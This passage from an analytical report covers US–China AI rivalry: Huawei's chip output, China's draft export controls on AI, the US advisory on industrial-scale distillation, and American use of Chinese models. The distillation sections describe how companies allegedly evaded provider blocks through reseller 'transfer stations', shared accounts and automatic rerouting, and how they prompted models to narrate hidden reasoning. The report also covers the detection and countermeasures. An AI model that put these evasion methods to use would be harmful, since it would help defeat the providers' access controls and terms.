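where $W$ is the number of wafers, $n$ the dies per wafer, $y$ the share that work, $S$ the supply of memory stacks and $k$ the stacks per chip. Suppose a die measures 650 square millimeters, so that about 80 fit on a wafer. If 40% work, each wafer gives 32 good dies, or 16 chips, and 50,000 wafers give 800,000 chips. If only 20% work, the same wafers give 400,000. But if Huawei has 2 million memory stacks and each chip needs eight, it can finish only 250,000 chips however many good dies it has.

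In September 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT would supply 2 million stacks in 2026. The other estimates are higher.

| Basis | What it counts | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | Ascend 910C chips that CXMT's new memory could supply | 250,000–300,000 |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | 910C chips that Huawei planned to make | About 600,000 |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | Dies for all Ascend chips, including some in stock | Up to 1.6 million, enough for 800,000 two-die chips |
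| IDC's first-half count, doubled | Huawei AI chips shipped in China | About 1.14 million |

Huawei had already shipped about twice SemiAnalysis's low figure by June, according to IDC. But SemiAnalysis's figure covered only new memory from CXMT, and Huawei had stockpiled foreign HBM before the ban and designed its own memory for the 950 series. IDC's count may also include smaller Ascend chips that need less memory. A total of 800,000 to 1.2 million chips for the year seems most likely, but some could contain parts made abroad years earlier.

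CSIS reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million Ascend dies from TSMC through intermediaries, enough for over a million 910C chips. Huawei's high shipments in 2025 and 2026 could therefore partly reflect a gap in the controls that has since closed. If so, its output will depend more on SMIC and Chinese memory as it uses up the TSMC dies.

Even a million chips a year is not many for all of China. Matching the largest American training runs might take 400,000–500,000 Ascend 950s, using the less favorable of the conversion rates applied to Liang's target. One developer would then need about half of Huawei's annual output, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent also want hundreds of thousands of chips.

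Export controls on chipmaking equipment seem to be tightening. A later issue from the Shenzhen Business Development Promotion Center (深圳市商务发展促进中心) summarized the Commerce Department's export control report for 2025. It described stricter licensing for China and chipmaking equipment as a priority in work with allies. Japan, which makes many of the machines that ASML and American companies don't, tightened its own controls in the summer of 2026.

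### Chinese pressure to avoid Nvidia

Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips even when Washington allowed them. In July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said that H20 sales would resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged back doors in the chip, which Nvidia denied. That September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

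The guidance seems strictest for state-funded data centers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new ones had to use Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

Chinese officials have been more flexible with private companies. In January 2026, customs officers told shipping agents that the H200 was not permitted, according to Reuters. By the end of that month, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had received conditional approval to buy it. So the government was apparently rationing Nvidia's chips. It wants Huawei to have enough customers but also wants Chinese developers to be able to train competitive models.

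Most of this guidance is known only from unnamed sources, and Beijing can change it without telling the public. Nvidia still shipped more AI chips in China than Huawei did in the first half of 2026, according to IDC, so the guidance was not a general ban. IDC's count doesn't show how many of Nvidia's chips were H200s.

### The October draft

On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce and science ministry issued Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's catalog of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine.

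The July 2025 version of the catalog, translated as MOFCOM's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), already had two parts. Companies may not export technologies in the first part and need a license to export those in the second. The July 2025 revision added battery manufacturing, a field in which China leads.

The table lists the main AI items in the October draft. It combines the item-by-item account in Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) with the accounts given by 荣 and the ministry's spokesperson.

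| Technology | License required | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Any of: at least $10^{26}$ operations in training; at least 2 trillion parameters; a place in the world's top 10 | None on performance alone |
| Models by training data | Trained on "important data" and offered as a service | Trained on "core data" and offered as a service |
| Agents | Any of: plans of 20 or more subtasks; 60 or more agents working together; 200 or more tools | High-performing agents mainly for defense, core government work or critical infrastructure |
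| AI chip design | Chips at 14 nanometers or below; advanced packaging | — |
| Computing clusters | Certain technologies for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips | — |
| Cyber tools | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities | AI that generates and alters malicious code |

The agent thresholds also set reliability standards. For example, an agent that splits a job into 20 subtasks meets the first threshold only if it divides the job correctly at least 80% of the time and completes at least 90% of the subtasks.

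A model needs to meet only one of the draft's three thresholds to require a license. DeepSeek's V4-Pro falls below the computing threshold by a factor of ten and the parameter threshold by a fifth. But 荣 places it among the world's ten best models, which would be enough. Token Runner reports that the draft determines the top ten using mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. A model could therefore need a license in March but not in September if competitors had overtaken it.

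The parameter threshold is more likely to matter for DeepSeek's next model than the computing threshold. It counts every parameter, active or not, so a V5 only 25% larger than V4-Pro would reach 2 trillion. To reach $10^{26}$ operations when trained on the same 33 trillion tokens, V5 would need about 505 billion active parameters, ten times as many as V4-Pro has.

The controls apply to moving technology out of China, not to selling a service that uses it. The ministry's spokesperson said companies could still offer restricted models abroad through APIs, apps, websites and online software (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Small versions that run on a user's device would also be outside the model controls. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would require a license.

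Suppose a bank in Dubai wants to use Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than 2 trillion parameters. The bank could call the model over the internet without restriction. If Baidu ran the model on its own cloud in Dubai, it could get an automatic license. If the bank wanted the weights on its own machines, Baidu would need an ordinary license.

Beijing's controls would be almost the reverse of the American security concern about DeepSeek. The DHS order mainly concerns data that hosted services send to China, but Beijing would not restrict those services. It would put the tightest controls on the version that runs on a foreign customer's own servers, where the data can stay out of China.

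The draft's hardware items restrict the design of advanced AI chips, including what Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) calls 2.5- and 3-dimensional chips. Products made with a listed technology are outside the controls, according to the ministry's answers in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), so Huawei could still sell finished Ascend chips abroad, although it could not freely license the designs. Chinese companies that send designs to foreign factories would get automatic licenses. Beijing evidently still wants access to those factories, and the obstacle for Huawei is the American rule.

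The draft is meant partly to keep Chinese AI companies from moving abroad with their technology. 荣 traces this aim partly to Manus, an agent developer that moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the deal in April 2026. Months before the draft came out, the commerce ministry had consulted AI and chip companies on how to prevent Western buyers from acquiring star startups, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

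The public could comment on the draft until November 15. The announcement gives no date for the final catalog, and none had appeared by October 28, when Token Runner checked. One part, a registration requirement, has been in force since October 16. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology to a foreign party or license it for use abroad. The same applies if a foreign party takes control of the technology's owner. Registration covers who receives the technology, where, for what purpose and at what price, but it is not a license.

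### What the draft could mean for open weights

The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so the controls would not cover V4-Pro's published weights. 荣 interprets the exemption as also covering the open versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

The rules would treat new releases differently because their weights are not yet public. The ministry offers an automatic license for these releases, and its spokesperson described approval as practically immediate. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports the same distinction between past and future releases.

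The first cases went smoothly. On October 22, *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, from the account 玉渊谭天, which is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing. It didn't name DeepSeek's model, which was most likely V4.1-Flash-1017, because DeepSeek published that model's weights the day after the rule took effect. MiniMax confirmed its own registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) pointed out that DeepSeek's models had been available abroad all along, so the news did not mean that Beijing had opened a new market to the company.

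The bigger change is that the Chinese government would learn of each major release beforehand and could object. Current officials favor open models, and an automatic license puts little burden on developers. But officials could later require ordinary review for the strongest models instead. According to Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), officials discussed in July restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Beijing would have to restrict a model before its developer publishes the weights.

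玉渊谭天 contrasts the draft, which uses the same technical thresholds for every destination, with the American AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into groups. It does not mention that Washington withdrew the framework in May 2025. The framework would also have controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, but it exempted open ones. China's proposed control on models is close to this one.

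### Do the controls slow Chinese AI or build up Huawei?

Supporters of the American controls argue that computing power is what Chinese developers lack most. Some of their best evidence comes from a 2024 interview in which Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and that money had never been a problem. Two years later, DeepSeek still blamed a shortage of computing power for limits on V4-Pro. Reuters also reports that the controls have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, but that Chinese rivals are finding ways to narrow the gap.

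Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei a market it could not have won otherwise. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called them a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Huang has an obvious commercial interest, but Huawei's later gains on Nvidia in IDC's count are consistent with his account. DeepSeek would also have much less reason to help design Ascend chips if it could order as many Blackwells as it wanted.

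Some commonly cited evidence doesn't help either side much. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were building very large models despite the restrictions, but parameter counts are a poor guide to computing power when a model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. Falling Nvidia sales are also ambiguous, because both Beijing's guidance and Washington's rules reduce them.

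Both arguments could be right, since the controls could slow Chinese AI for several years and still leave Huawei stronger at the end. The disagreement is mostly about how large each effect is and which controls cause it. Restricting Nvidia's chips creates demand for Huawei's Ascend chips, whereas restricting chipmaking machines and memory limits their supply. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, more demand won't give China more chips this year, but it will let Huawei charge more, invest more and attract more programmers to its software, which will matter later.

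Better evidence would come from the following:

- **Huawei's orders when Nvidia's chips are available.** If private companies with permission to buy H200s cut their Ascend orders, Huawei's market still depends on the controls. If they keep ordering, it has probably become self-sustaining.
- **What limits Ascend output.** Unsold chips would suggest weak demand. Long waits, together with idle dies for lack of memory, would show that the HBM controls work.
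- **Where Chinese models fall behind.** A shortage of computing power should show up most in pre-training, in the number of experiments and in serving many users. If the gap to American models closes while Chinese developers still have far fewer chips, computing power matters less than supporters think.
- **When DeepSeek began advising Huawei, and on what terms.** A start soon after the company lost access to a particular Nvidia chip would support the critics.

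The first of these would be the most informative, but inside China it is hard to tell a company's preference from official pressure. Chinese companies' data centers abroad offer a cleaner comparison, because Beijing's guidance is probably weaker there and companies can often rent Nvidia chips from local providers. If they chose Ascend chips there at similar prices, despite the American warning, that would be strong evidence that Huawei no longer needs the controls to find customers.

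## Models crossing the border in both directions

Export controls on chips don't stop Chinese developers from sending questions to American models over the internet and training on the answers. The US government has accused Chinese companies of stealing this way. American companies also download Chinese models and build products on them, which the government has mostly not restricted outside its own systems.

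### The September advisory

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They made the accusation in joint advisory AA26-251a, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to companies using it in bulk, against the providers' terms, to copy the most valuable abilities of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

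| Company | Period | Main accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Used 12 American models to train R1 and V3, especially in reasoning, legal work, writing and agent tasks |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models' coding and customer service |
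| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Used Claude and Gemini to improve M2, and tried to make Claude Code believe it was a MiniMax product |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Used Claude and GPT-5 models to improve Step 4's coding and agent work |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

American providers block customers in China, so the companies allegedly bought access through "transfer stations", gray-market resellers that hide where requests come from. They also shared premium subscriptions among many developers and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

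The agencies list GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used by mid-2025, but the first two came out in August 2025 and the third at the end of September, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. Even Claude 3.7 came out a month after R1, though the agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025. The list for Moonshot AI includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download under a permissive license.

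The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but don't compare the distilled data with the companies' other training data. They also dispute DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The objection is fair, though DeepSeek had said from the start that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research.

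The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld pointed out that they present no direct evidence of state direction. In January, eight Chinese government agencies did publish a manufacturing policy that supports distillation, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents. The government documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction for companies to distill American models.

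As Bot Mutiny noted, the DHS order does not cite the advisory, which came later. CISA had helped write the advisory, so DHS could still have mentioned it in the October notice. But distillation harms the American developers whose models are copied and does not make an agency that uses DeepSeek less secure.

### What a model can learn from another model's answers

In the textbook form of distillation, a developer controls both models and trains the student to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token. Training reduces

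$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_t \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v),$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$ at position $t$. An outsider who uses an American API normally gets only the text. The formula then shrinks to

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the token the teacher actually wrote. Suppose the teacher gave 60% to "therefore" and 30% to "so". With the full method, the student learns both numbers. From the text alone, it learns only that the teacher wrote "therefore" this time, so it needs many more examples to learn the same thing.

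American providers also hide most of the reasoning their models do before answering. The advisory describes a way around this. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* explains that the developer asks the model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. This new explanation may differ from the original reasoning, but it can still be a good worked example. LawAI, a legal research institute, found no evidence that distillers had obtained full hidden reasoning or token probabilities.

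A model can learn a lot from another model's text alone. In its R1 paper of January 2025, DeepSeek described training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters then solved 72.6% of the problems on a hard mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size by large-scale reinforcement learning, it solved 47%. Training the small model on R1's output therefore worked better and took less computing power. But this method requires a stronger model to exist first, and DeepSeek's researchers wrote that surpassing that model might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

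Much smaller sets can be useful too. AsiaOne describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and built 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because, although querying an American model is expensive, the developer can keep the answer and reuse it for training.

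Distillation replaces much less of pre-training. Even 10 billion distilled tokens would be only 0.03% of the 33 trillion DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. Distillation also doesn't supply the chips to run the finished model, or the engineering that makes it cheap to serve. For example, DeepSeek can't have learned from American models' answers how to fit its expert layers to Huawei's network.

### How much of China's progress it explains

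American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, two months before the advisory. The Americans warned that some of the collection could amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. China has been much less conciliatory in public. Its embassy called similar White House accusations in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In September, an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

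The same US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne gives no measurements from either side, and both have an interest in their answer. American companies could slow China down by policing their customers better if distillation is the main cause, but otherwise Chinese developers would keep improving even if those companies shut out every distiller.

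For DeepSeek, the best public numbers come from Anthropic, and they support the second view. According to the law and policy site Just Security, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in February 2026 of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes about 150,000 of those exchanges, less than 1%, to DeepSeek and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same actors. This evidence is more specific than anything in the public advisory, though it covers only what Anthropic detected on its own service.

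A set of 150,000 examples is still about a fifth as large as the one DeepSeek used to train its small models, so it could have helped with a particular skill, but it is very unlikely to explain most of V4's abilities. The AI newsletter Interconnects likewise judged the likely impact of the three campaigns very mixed. It argued that distillation helps most when a developer has no training pipeline of its own for a skill, and that much distillation is routine work such as cleaning up existing data.

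Chinese developers may also distill because they can't easily buy good data at home. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* reports that one team tried Chinese data vendors and found the quality too poor to be worth the time. American developers can spend heavily on experts who write and grade training examples, while Claude's answers are a cheap substitute for a Chinese company with less money and worse vendors.

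Distillation probably explains a good part of the progress in coding and agent work at some companies, and a small part of DeepSeek's. It would be a better test if American providers actually cut off access. If Chinese models then fell behind mainly in the skills that the agencies list, Washington's view would look much stronger.

### Stopping it

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended that American AI companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they find with one another and with cloud platforms, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. According to SecureWorld, the altered answers could contain less reasoning, follow a different but correct line of reasoning, or vary in style. The provider would not tell the customer about the changes, because a distiller who knew would switch accounts.

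The Next Web objected that every false alarm leaves an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know it. If distillers are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 24,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 21,600 distillers and nearly 100,000 ordinary customers. More than four in five of the degraded accounts would belong to ordinary customers. In an Associated Press story carried by Michigan Public (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared the search to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", but thought cooperation among American labs could help.

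The providers could also sue, but probably not easily. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, so a distiller may be breaking a contract. Such a contract is hard to enforce against a company in China that signed up through a reseller under a false name. Trade secret law looks like a poor fit because, as LawAI argues, a distiller receives the same kind of output as any legitimate customer. A US appeals court let a trade secret claim over the mass scraping of insurance quotes go ahead, but that defendant had allegedly taken a large part of a proprietary database. American AI companies are also awkward plaintiffs. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that they themselves face lawsuits from writers, artists and publishers over training data.

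### Chinese models in American products

American developers also build on Chinese models, usually with permission. Hsiao (2026) reported in July, in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, that prominent American developers had released products based on Chinese open models. In March 2026, for example, the popular American coding tool Cursor released a model called Composer 2 without saying what it was based on. A user found a reference to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 in the tool's traffic, and Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi and trained it further. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called fast and cheap.

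Large American cloud companies host DeepSeek's models too. Microsoft and Amazon both began offering R1 in January 2025, within days of its release. In May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the company did not let employees use DeepSeek's app because of concerns about data going to China and about propaganda. The app runs on DeepSeek's service, whereas Microsoft was selling access to the weights on its own servers.

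It is much harder to say how common this is. Longpre and colleagues counted downloads from Hugging Face in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many companies' models, publishes weekly token counts, which the Chinese press compared by country in February 2026. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed American companies in late 2025. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a rough estimate for startups that pitch to the firm.

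| Measure | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, year to August 2025 | 17.1% for Chinese models, 15.8% for American ones | Where the downloaders are, and whether they ever use the model |
| OpenRouter traffic, February 9–15, 2026 | 4.1 trillion tokens for Chinese models, 2.9 trillion for American ones | Customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google |
| Menlo Ventures survey, late 2025 | Chinese open models have about 1% of companies' API use | Models hidden inside products the companies buy |
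| Casado's estimate, 2025 | 16–24% of startups use a Chinese open model | Established companies, and startups that pitch elsewhere |

The results are compatible because they cover different groups. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch models often, and only about half of its usage comes from the United States. Big companies mostly sign contracts with American providers. Casado's figure was first widely repeated as a claim that 80% of startups used Chinese models, but he meant 80% of the startups that used open models, which were 20–30% of the total.

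Downloads are the weakest of these measures. An automated test system can download the same small model thousands of times, while a cloud company can download a large one once and serve it to a million people. All four measures predate V4, so they may understate American use now. Chinese models seem to have a substantial share among American startups and independent developers, and a small share among large companies.

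### Why developers choose them

Price is the most obvious reason. When V4 came out in April, DeepSeek listed V4-Pro at $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.7. A coding agent that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million would cost $20.88 with V4-Pro and $75 with Claude. With V4-Flash, at $0.14 and $0.28, it would cost $1.68.

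A weaker model can cost more overall despite a lower price per token, because it may need more attempts. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. An American company that runs a DeepSeek model through a cloud provider to avoid DeepSeek's servers may also pay more than DeepSeek charges.

Open weights also let Cursor retrain Kimi for its own product and keep the result, an advantage that a price cut by OpenAI wouldn't remove. A company that builds on Claude or GPT has to accept the provider's terms, and the provider can withdraw the model.

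### What the federal order changes for private users

The DHS order gives most private users no direct reason to stop using DeepSeek, but it could affect them through companies that sell to the government.

Suppose a software company sells a contract review tool to 200 law firms and three federal agencies, and the tool runs on DeepSeek's weights. The company must replace the model for the agencies. It may keep DeepSeek for the law firms, but would then have to maintain two versions and test every change twice. If DeepSeek saves the company $150,000 a year and the second version costs $250,000, the company will drop DeepSeek for everyone. A larger company with more private customers might keep DeepSeek for them. The replacement could be another Chinese model, such as Qwen.

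Private customers' security reviews could have a wider effect than the contracting rules, because most software companies have no federal contracts but nearly all have customers who ask about security. Banks and hospitals routinely ask software vendors which outside services handle their data, and many now ask about AI models. A reviewer who approves DeepSeek takes a personal risk for a saving that mostly goes to someone else. The order gives that reviewer an official document to cite when refusing, and a cautious reviewer may not distinguish DeepSeek's app from its weights running on an American server.

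No one appears to have published a measurement of either effect yet, and the order had been public for only about six weeks by early December. A fall in DeepSeek's American traffic would not be enough to show an effect, because users also leave for better models. It would be stronger evidence if DeepSeek lost business customers in the United States while Qwen and Kimi, which have similar prices and licenses, did not.

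### Proposals to restrict private use

In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, made the broadest proposal, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Read literally, it could have made downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime. Congress has not passed it.

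The Commerce Department already has a narrower power to prohibit transactions in technology from foreign adversaries if they pose an undue security risk. In June 2024 it used this power to ban Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling antivirus software to anyone in the United States. A similar decision could end sales of DeepSeek's API in the United States. Free weights would be harder to ban this way because there is often no sale.

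The department could also put DeepSeek on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist. *DeepSeek Remains Unrestricted by US Government Amid Growing AI Competition* (Miller, 2026) reports that, as of June 2026, the government had decided not to. Listing mainly restricts what American companies may export to the listed firm, so it would make it harder for DeepSeek to buy American technology but wouldn't by itself stop an American startup from running V4.

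The US could also impose sanctions over distillation. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed a bipartisan bill to identify foreign companies that copy closed American models and punish them, possibly with sanctions. The Next Web observed that governments tend to publish detailed advisories like September's shortly before they discuss sanctions. Depending on the terms, sanctions could bar Americans from paying DeepSeek for its API while leaving the published weights available.

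To reduce private use of the weights, Washington would probably have to stop American cloud companies from hosting them. Few users have enough memory to run V4.1-Flash themselves, so under a hosting ban most would have to turn to smaller Chinese models, foreign hosts or an American alternative. Beijing could also reduce the supply of new models by using its draft export rules to hold back future weights.
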